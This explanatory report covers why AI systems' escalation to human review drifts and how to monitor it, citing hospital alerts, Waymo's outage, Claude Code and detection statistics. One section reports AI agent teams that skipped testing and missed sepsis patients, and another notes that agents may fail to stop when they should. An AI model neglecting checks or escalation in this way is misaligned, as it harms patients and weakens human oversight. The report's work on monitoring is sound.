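| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Patients with an alert each day | 953 | 1,363 |
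| Share with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise came from hospitals having fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. If none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the same 953 alerts would have covered 14% of the remaining patients. The rest came from 410 additional alerts a day.

Wong and colleagues didn't check whether the alerts were correct, so recall could have risen or fallen. Many of the extra alerts may have been justified, because the remaining patients were sicker on average, but nurses had to deal with all of them. At the University of Michigan, the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported too many, so the model's escalation recall there was zero from then on, however well it ranked patients.

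### A new model behind an old threshold

A company that replaces its model often keeps the old threshold. In the invented example below, both models process the same 10,000 claims, and the only exceptions are claims the model would decide wrongly.

| | Old model, threshold 0.95 | New model, threshold 0.95 | New model, threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 92.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
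| Escalation rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Exceptions escalated | 600 of 760 | 200 of 600 | 510 of 600 |
| Escalation precision | 30% | 40% | 25.5% |
| **Escalation recall** | 79% | 33% | 85% |
| **Missed exceptions** | 160 | 400 | 90 |

The new model is more accurate but also more confident, so its confidence falls below the old threshold of 0.95 on far fewer claims. If the company keeps that threshold, every figure it can easily see improves. Accuracy is higher on the test set, staff review a quarter as many claims, and a larger share of those reviews find a problem. But missed exceptions rise from 160 to 400. With a threshold of 0.99, the new model would have been better than the old one for the same amount of review.

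If the new model were less confident than the old one, the escalation rate would jump instead and recall would probably rise. Either way, the rate changes abruptly on the day the model is replaced, which makes this cause easier to identify than a gradual change in the cases. But the company has to know the date, and a supplier may update a model without telling its customers.

When a language model decides for itself when to escalate, the threshold depends on the model. The implicit thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 points in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, so a company that switched from the first to the second could get a very different escalation policy without having chosen it.

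### Learning only from reviewed cases

Companies often retrain a system on cases that people have reviewed, because those have reliable labels. The system then improves on the kinds of cases it already escalates, but its confident mistakes go uncorrected because nobody reviews them.

In the earlier stream of 1,000 claims, the system escalated 200 and caught 60 of 100 exceptions. Suppose the 40 it missed all involve a forged invoice template that the system accepts as genuine. After retraining, the system correctly decides 50 of the 60 exceptions it used to escalate, so they are no longer exceptions. It also stops escalating 100 claims that never needed review. The escalation rate falls from 20% to 5%, which staff take as a sign that the system has learned from their work.

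The 40 forgeries still get through. Recall has fallen from 60% to 20% (10 of 50), although the system makes no more errors than before. An evaluator should therefore report the number of missed exceptions alongside recall, because recall can fall just because a system no longer needs help with the easier exceptions. The greater danger would come later, if fraudsters noticed that the template works and sent 400 forged invoices instead of 40, since the escalation rate would barely change.

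Retraining can make a blind spot worse if the company treats every unreviewed decision as correct. The forged invoices then enter the training data as valid claims, and the system becomes more confident about the next ones. In the ASPEST experiments, the overconfidence that remained after retraining was a milder form of this problem. Adding cases from a random audit to the training data gives the system at least some examples of its confident mistakes.

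### Targets and rules

A system can meet a target for fewer escalations whether it improves or gets worse. Suppose a manager has to halve the 200 escalations in the same stream of claims. If staff improve the routing signal and remove 100 unnecessary escalations, recall stays at 60%. If they remove 100 at random, they still meet the target, but recall falls to about 30%.

Pricing can create the same pressure. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This protects clients from paying for a chatbot that fails, but Zendesk also earns more when fewer customers reach a person.

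A new California law will instead push businesses toward more escalation from 1 January 2027. The law, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During regular business hours, they must let customers ask for a person through ordinary commands, menu choices or spoken requests. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Hospitals are exempt for communications about care and billing.

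The law makes every customer request for a person an exception. Suppose a company handles 1,000 chats and escalates 200, including 60 of the 100 exceptions. Under the law, another 100 customers ask for a person, and the company connects 90 of them.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | 20% | 29% |
| Exceptions | 100 | 200 |
| Exceptions escalated | 60 | 150 |
| Escalation recall | 60% | 75% |
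| Missed exceptions of the original kind | 40 | 40 |

Recall rises by 15 points even though the chatbot has become no better at recognising its own mistakes. As with the FHA's 2019 change to mortgage referrals, the company should calculate recall separately for cases that a rule reserves for a person and for cases the system would get wrong.

Companies may also try to reduce the number of requests. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, led a business coalition that asked lawmakers to let AI assistants address customers' concerns before escalation. Under the final text, the 15 minutes start when the customer asks for a person, so companies have a reason to have their chatbots settle the matter first. That is useful if the answer is right, but a customer who gives up before asking leaves no request in the log. An earlier draft included a requirement, absent from the final law,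 that companies keep a process for complaints from people who couldn't reach anyone. Those complaints would have revealed some of the missed exceptions.

### Reviewers lose attention or skill

Reviewers can get worse at noticing exceptions while the system stays the same. This lowers the reviewer success rate but doesn't change the escalation rate or recall, because recall counts every exception that reaches a person, whether or not the person notices it.

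One cause is that real problems become rare among the cases reviewers see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for a target object missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in 100 did. Escalating more cases can therefore reduce the number of real problems that reviewers catch. Suppose a system escalates 450 of 500 real problems and reviewers recognise 90% of them, or 405. Raising the threshold so that the system escalates more cases might bring the 450 up to 475, but also add so many unnecessary cases that tired reviewers recognise only 80% of the real problems, or 380.

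A decline in reviewers' accuracy can also go undetected if the same reviewers carry out the audits. In the earlier audit of System A, staff found 450 exceptions among the escalated cases and estimated that the system had missed another 54, for a recall of 89%. If reviewers begin to overlook a fifth of exceptions in both escalated and non-escalated cases, they will count 360 and estimate 43, which still gives a recall of 89%.

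People may also lose skill by relying on AI. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out growths on the screen. Doctors then used the AI for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

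Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 examinations after it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

But the study didn't randomly assign the periods, and the patients differed. Women made up 62% of patients before and 55% after. Adenomas were more common in men, so the later group should have had more adenomas, and the change in sex ratio can't explain the fall. Other differences could, such as how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find but which the researchers didn't report. *Augmentation or erosion* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the growths doctors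 missed may mainly have been the less dangerous ones.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
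| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, but their trial can't rule out a lasting one. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland.

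A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single centre for three years. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI didn't decline, although the doctors' growing experience over that time could have hidden a loss.

A company that relies on people for escalated cases should worry most about the Polish pattern, because its reviewers use the system every day but must still work well on the cases where it can't help.

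### Users stop approving each step

With some agents, each user decides how much to supervise. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user to approve every action, which is a form of escalation required by a rule, but users can turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

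Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The comparison doesn't prove that experience makes people more trusting. Someone who reaches 750 sessions in a few months is probably an enthusiast, and may have been willing to approve everything from the start. People who had a bad experience with automatic approval may have left.

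Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A system aware of its own uncertainty would do this, but the increase doesn't show that Claude asked when it needed to. The invented figures below show how recall could fall while the number of questions more than doubles.

| Per 100 turns | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
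| Turns where the agent should ask | 4 | 20 |
| Turns where it should ask and does | 3 | 7 |
| **Recall** | 75% | 35% |

Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. To measure recall, somebody would have to review a random sample of finished work and find the points where the agent should have stopped but didn't.

Counting interruptions can't replace that check. About a third (32%) supplied missing technical context or corrections, and some of those probably followed a missed exception. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If a user with automatic approval is away when the agent deletes the wrong file, there is no interruption to count. The automatic approval rate measures only the user's settings. When a user turns approvals off, the escalation rate drops sharply, but recall falls only if some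 of the lost requests would have stopped a mistake.

### Many cases escalate at once

A review queue that works on ordinary days can fail when one event makes many cases uncertain at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for an answer.

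Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. According to Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator (2026), the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

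A small shortage of reviewers is enough to cause this. If ten workers each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request, together they can answer 1,200 an hour. At 1,000 requests an hour, most cars wait only briefly. At 1,500, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after one hour a car that asks for help waits 15 minutes.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Workers had to retrieve the car after the others. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a later hearing, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since one car can stop several times. The account also reports that Waymo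 cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires.

Escalation recall may have been excellent that evening, because the cars requested help whenever their confidence was low, but the harm came from the wait. A review costs more when each new request delays the others. If the cost rises from 10 to 40 dollars while an error still costs 200 dollars, the confidence below which the cost rule escalates a case falls from 0.95 to 0.80. A system that keeps its usual threshold in a surge will therefore escalate too much.

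Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation supports this. The company had set cautious confirmation rules in its early days and hadn't yet adapted them to a larger fleet. Waymo wouldn't tell the hearing how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't work out how close to its limit the system normally runs.

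Waymo now marks areas with a power cut so that its cars can cross dark signals with fewer requests to remote workers. This will reduce the escalation rate in the next power cut. Whether it also leads to more unsafe crossings depends on how often those workers used to tell a car to wait, which Waymo hasn't published. The company has also pointed out that nobody can be certain whether a stopped car needed help without an expert review of each stop.

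California's customer service law allows for this kind of surge by excusing companies that can't connect customers in time because of emergencies, including power cuts and computer outages.

### One agent becomes a team

Companies increasingly split work between several AI agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team is as careful as a single agent using the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

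The agents could not catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the spending limit, so they had to either miss too many patients or overspend. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that couldn't contact each other. The table shows how many percentage points lower the sepsis detection rate was, on average, for the teams' software than for the single agent's.

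| Claude model | Difference for the team |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem if they discovered it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

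That calculation doesn't prove the cause. The researchers used another AI model to record the behaviours in the transcripts, and gave it the number of patients the software had missed beforehand. It had to quote evidence for each finding, but knowing the number may still have biased it towards finding failures in the bad runs. On a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained the gap less clearly. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

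Requiring the coding agents to escalate safety concerns to the manager didn't close the gap, probably because an agent can't escalate a problem it never looked for. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better. Combining this with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable arrangement.

The manager was an AI agent, so the experiment doesn't test escalation to a person, but it does suggest how a company's escalation rate could be misleading. If the company counts messages between agents as escalations, the rate may rise when a team of agents takes over, even though people see no more cases. If it counts only cases that reach a person, the rate may fall because each agent assumes that another has dealt with the problem.

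### Which causes have appeared in live use?

| Cause | Evidence from live use | Evidence from experiments or past records |
|---|---|---|
| Cases change | Sepsis alerts more than doubled as a share of patients | Kidney-injury models overestimated risk in later records |
| New model, old threshold | None found | Models on the same task have very different thresholds |
| Learning only from reviewed cases | None found | Models stayed overconfident in tests |
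| Targets and rules | The FHA changed which mortgages need review; California's rule hasn't started | None found |
| Reviewers change | Detection fell in Poland, with no lasting fall in Norway | Volunteers missed more targets when targets were rare |
| Users stop approving steps | Experienced Claude Code users approve automatically more often | None found |
| Many cases at once | Waymo's backlog in San Francisco | None needed to show that it happens |
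| One agent becomes a team | None found | Teams' software missed more sepsis cases |

None of the live examples includes a count of missed exceptions before and after the change. The best-documented ones were the hardest to overlook, because nurses complained about the alerts and taxis stopped in the street and blocked traffic. A new model with an old threshold, or a blind spot that survives retraining, can lower the escalation rate, which may look like an improvement. The lack of live examples of these causes is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

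## How can drift be detected, and when should the escalation rule change?

When drift stops traffic or exhausts nurses, people notice it without any monitoring. To detect other kinds, a company has to measure the same few things from the day the system goes live, so that it has a baseline.

### Five live measures

| Measure | What a change can mean | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalation rate**, by type of case | The cases, the model or the threshold changed | Whether the right cases reached people |
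| **Escalation precision**, from blind review of some escalated cases | The system escalates more or fewer cases it could have handled, or exceptions became more or less common | How many exceptions it missed |
| **Missed exceptions**, from a standing random audit | The system acts on more or fewer cases it should have escalated | The cause |
| **Reviewer success rate**, from second checks of finished reviews | Reviewers are more tired or less skilled, or their cases are harder | Whether other cases should have reached them |
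| **Waiting time** | There are too few reviewers, or too many cases arrived at once | Whether the reviewers' answers are right |

The escalation rate needs to be split by type of case because opposite changes can cancel out in the overall rate. Suppose an insurer receives 500 claims a day, 100 of them for surgery. The system used to escalate 60 surgery claims and 100 others each day. Now it escalates 20 surgery claims and 140 others. The overall rate is still 32%, but the rate for surgery claims has fallen from 60% to 20%.

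Averages can also hide long waits. If 95 cases wait 10 minutes and five wait 10 hours, the average is about 40 minutes, which isn't close to any actual wait. The company should record the longest waits too.

### Quick signals and slow ones

Suppose System A's 10,000 cases arrive over four weeks, 500 each working day. It handles 6,800 of them alone, and 50 of those (0.74%) are missed exceptions. Then the miss rate rises to 2%, or 136 missed exceptions every four weeks.

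The escalation rate is available the same evening. With 500 cases and a usual rate of 32%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a chart with limits at three standard errors would raise an alarm below 26% or above 38%. A new model that cut the rate to 15% would trigger the alarm on the first day. But the 86 extra misses could leave the rate unchanged if, for example, the system began accepting 86 forged invoices that it used to escalate and escalated 86 ordinary claims instead.

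The audit can detect this change, but it takes weeks. For a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the normal approximation gives the number of checks as:

***n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²**

With *p*₀ = 0.0074 and *p*₁ = 0.02, *n* is about 420. At 100 checks a week, reaching that number takes a little over four weeks, during which the system misses about 140 exceptions.

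Even the estimate of 420 checks is slightly low, because the approximation is poor for rare events. In 420 checks, staff would expect about three misses at the old rate and eight at the new one. If they raise the alarm at seven or more misses, they keep false alarms below 5% but detect the rise only about 74% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 510 checks.

Bigger changes can be detected sooner. If the miss rate rose to 5%, about 85 checks would be enough, which is less than a week's work. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same pattern for its own method, whose expected detection delay shrinks as the increase in error grows.

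The quick signals still help staff decide where to look. If the escalation rate for surgery claims suddenly halves, staff can check 200 extra surgery claims that week instead of waiting for the standing audit to find enough of them.

### Repeated looks at the data

The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test. If staff run a fresh test every four weeks on a system that never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of 13 tests is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%.

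Repeatedly testing one growing sample causes the same problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this with a standard test designed to limit false alarms to 10%. The test raised false alarms about 10% of the time when they ran it once, but well over 10% when they kept rerunning it as data arrived. Correcting for the number of tests restores the 10% limit but makes real changes harder to detect.

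A sequential test can detect drift while keeping the chance of a false alarm below a set limit, however often anyone checks. It calculates an upper bound on the system's original error rate and a lower bound on its live error rate, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than an agreed tolerance. Repeated checks don't break the false alarm limit because the live bound is wide enough to hold at every moment. The test also works when labels arrive late or in batches.

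The tolerance lets the test ignore harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and set the tolerance at a 10-point rise in the error rate. Of the distortions, only shifting the digits within the image consistently raised the error rate by more than that, although it looked like the mildest one to a person.

A simpler sequential test for System A keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each missed exception in the audit multiplies the score by 0.02/0.0074, or 2.70. Each correctly handled case multiplies it by 0.98/0.9926, or 0.987. An alarm goes off if the score reaches 20, and the chance of that ever happening is at most 1 in 20 if the miss rate is still 0.74% or lower. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes an alarm of this kind for AI agents that use tools, so that a run can stop or go to a person before the agent gives a risky answer.

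The table shows the score if staff find exactly two misses in every 100 checks.

| Week | Checks so far | Misses so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 200 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 300 | 6 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 400 | 8 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 500 | 10 | 39.8 |

Staff who update the score weekly would raise the alarm in week 5. Because the sequential test lets staff look at any time, it requires more misses for an alarm than the single test does, nine rather than seven after 420 checks.

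The score also falls while the system works well, so after a good year it would be close to zero and would take months to recover. One remedy is to start a new test every week and act when any test's score reaches 20. A false alarm will then happen eventually, but the guarantee limits how often false alarms occur. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result showing that weekly tests with a 5% limit run for an average of at least 20 weeks before a false alarm. With a 1% limit, the average is at least 100 weeks, but real changes take longer to detect.

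### Faster alarms and unreliable ones

Machine labels can help detect drift slightly sooner. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, added prediction-powered inference to the sequential test. At each step they had one true label and 15 labels from another AI model. They gave a small language model harder questions from step 200, and its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone and at about step 500 when they added the machine labels.

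That saved only 30 of 250 steps. A better labelling model helped more, bringing the alarm forward to about step 450. But these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default. Most companies would find that too high, and a stricter limit would lengthen every delay.

Sequential guarantees also fail when their assumptions are false. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), detectors of this type raised alarms in all 135 runs on replayed data from real forecasting systems, at every threshold tested. The automatic response to the alarms then caused damage. The paper recommends reporting how many alarms a detector raises on clean data. A company can measure this by replaying data from a period when audits found nothing wrong.

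In lending, a recession can raise defaults everywhere even if the model still ranks borrowers well. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) therefore takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests which loans defaulted. This test can detect when the model gets worse at telling good loans from bad, but by design it does not detect a general rise in risk, so the lender has to monitor that separately.

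### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

A company can also let the threshold move a little with each error that people find. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, aim to keep the share of errors that no person checks at a chosen level, α. A person reviews every case below the threshold, plus a random share γ of those above it. When a review finds an error, the threshold changes by:

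- −η × α if the case was below the threshold;
- +η × (1 − γ − α)/γ if it was a spot check above the threshold.

The step size η controls how far the threshold moves at each step. With α = 10%, γ = 5% and η = 0.001, an error below the threshold lowers it by 0.0001, while an error found in a spot check raises it by 0.017. The second step is 170 times as large, mainly because each error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors above the threshold. The two kinds of step balance when people fail to check exactly 10% of all errors.

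The method needs no assumption about how the cases or the model change, and the confidence scores need not be calibrated, but it does assume that reviewers are always right. Gibbs and colleagues proved that the expected share of unchecked errors differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. In this example, the numerator is 1,020. System A produces about 500 errors in four weeks, so the bound would guarantee nothing at first and would take about a year and a half to fall to 10 percentage points. A larger η speeds this up but makes the threshold swing more. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare, as they are in a good system.

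### Labels from escalated cases only

Without the spot checks, a threshold that adjusts itself can stay wrong. Suppose a system is right on 80% of dental claims, and the company escalates any type of claim on which the system's estimated accuracy is below 85%. By luck, the system is right on the first ten dental claims that people review, which happens about 11% of the time. The company estimates an accuracy of 100%, stops escalating dental claims and gets no more labels for them. If bad luck had made the system look worse than it was, the company would have kept escalating these claims and used the new labels to correct its estimate.

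*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a cautious estimate of accuracy. After ten right answers out of ten, the 95% lower bound is 74%, so the company would keep escalating. The bound would reach 85% after 19 right answers in a row. The method also lowers the threshold when the review queue is long. The queue slows learning too, because a label arrives only after someone finishes the review.

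But the method assumes that accuracy at each confidence level never changes. If a company rightly stops escalating dental claims because the system is good at them this year, it will have no labels to show that the system has become bad at them next year. The company can detect this kind of drift only by checking cases that the system handled alone. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) proves guarantees for one form of checking, in which each label is revealed with a fixed probability.

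### SHIFT-JEV

In October 2026, *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues) tested a fuller system that monitors a language model, sets its risk threshold and decides whether to accept retraining. The model picks from a fixed list of options, such as possible topics for a customer's message. A separate score estimates the risk that the choice is wrong, and the system withholds the answer when that risk is above the threshold.

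To set the threshold, the researchers used half of the labelled cases to build the risk score and propose thresholds. They then tried the thresholds on the other half, from strictest to most permissive, and stopped at the first whose error rate could plausibly exceed the target. With at least 90% probability, this keeps selective risk within the target, provided future cases come from the same known population as the labelled ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of case.

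The researchers therefore tested nine changed settings, with three training runs each. The target was an error rate of at most 10% on the answers the system gave.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 33% | 60% |
| Average selective risk | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Tests that exceeded the target | 4 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

With a stricter target error rate of 5%, neither model exceeded the target in any of the 27 tests. But in five of the six training runs, the system could not certify any threshold, so it answered no cases. With 400 labelled cases in the second half, the measured error rate among answered cases had to be below about 2% to 3% to prove that the true rate was under 5%. A monitoring report should always give coverage next to the error rate, because a system that escalates every case will have no recorded errors.

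The experiment also compared ways to detect change. When the researchers altered how common each answer was, detectors based on confidence or on the content of the cases detected the change in at most 1% of streams. A simple test that compared the mix of the model's answers with the usual mix detected it in 95% to 99% of streams, after about 36 cases. This test needs no labels, so any company could run it, but it raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams, against an intended 5%. The changes in how common each answer was didn't reduce the models' accuracy, so an alarm from this test is a reason to audit, not evidence of harm.

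After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV switches to a stricter threshold if it has one. The researchers compared it with a simpler system that kept its threshold. On a set of exam questions, the share of streams with an error rate above 10% was 44% with SHIFT-JEV and 98% with the simpler system for the smaller model, and 84% and 100% for the larger one. A stricter threshold doesn't help if the answers that still pass it are no safer, and on requests that often fitted none of the options, the smaller model's share was higher with SHIFT-JEV, at 38% compared with 20%.

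New labels made it possible to set a new threshold for each kind of case, but 160 labels were too few to make those thresholds reliable. The smaller model still had an error rate of 11.6% on its original tasks. The check on retraining, which used only 80 cases, never accepted a useless update, but for the larger model it rejected one that seemed to improve accuracy by 2.5 to 7.5 points. All the models were small, so their error rates are weak evidence about leading systems, but the number of labels needed depends on statistics, not model size.

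### Recompute, rescore or rerun

READY, the test of AI systems on clinical audits, includes rules for what to repeat after a change. Chatrath and colleagues tie each result to a recorded version of the model, tools, cases and scoring method.

| What changed | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reliability target, the cost of a review or the assumed reviewer success rate | Recompute the threshold from saved results | A review now costs 15 dollars instead of 10 |
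| The definition of a correct result | Rescore the saved runs, if they contain everything the new definition needs | The insurer now requires a reason for each refusal |
| The model, its tools or the mix of cases | Rerun the system and test it again | The supplier updates the model |

If reviewers are right 90% of the time and errors cost $200 each, the cost rule's threshold in the first example falls from 0.85 to 0.825, and the change doesn't require running the system again.

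READY also requires new held-out cases whenever someone changes the escalation rule after seeing the test results. A standing audit can supply them. For example, the company could choose a threshold using cases checked from January to March, then test it on cases checked from April to June. It would also need to check escalated cases from both periods, since the audit covers only cases the system handled alone.

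When reviewers succeed less often, the cost rule lowers the threshold, which means less escalation, but a fixed reliability target like READY's requires more. The first step should usually be to find out why the reviews got worse.

Changing the threshold works when the score still ranks cases well but its values have shifted. It doesn't help with confident mistakes. If the system gives forged invoices a confidence score of 0.99, a threshold high enough to catch them would send nearly every claim to human reviewers. A rule that escalates every invoice with the template used in the forgeries would send them far fewer until the company can retrain the model.

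### What regulators expect

Since 2022, American law has let makers of medical devices get a plan for future changes approved along with the device. Under guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised in December 2024, a plan for an AI device should include the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer could use such a plan to adjust an escalation threshold within stated limits without applying for approval again. It would have to decide in advance what evidence justifies an adjustment, which also protects against choosing a threshold that looked good only by chance.

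Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, high-risk systems that continue to learn similarly don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers must collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them, and suspend use if they have reason to think a system presents a serious enough risk.

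In 2011 guidance on models, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called on American banks to monitor their models continually, compare predictions with outcomes, and track cases where staff overrode a model. The agencies treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that the model might need revision. The same reasoning applies to escalation, as long as the bank checks whether the overrides were right.

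None of these texts specifies how many cases to audit or what threshold should trigger an alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* noted in April 2026 that sequential methods, which could help set such thresholds, had not yet been applied to judging whether there is enough evidence behind a system's oversight. A company can meet a general duty to monitor with only a chart of its escalation rate, unless its regulator asks how many unescalated cases a person has checked.
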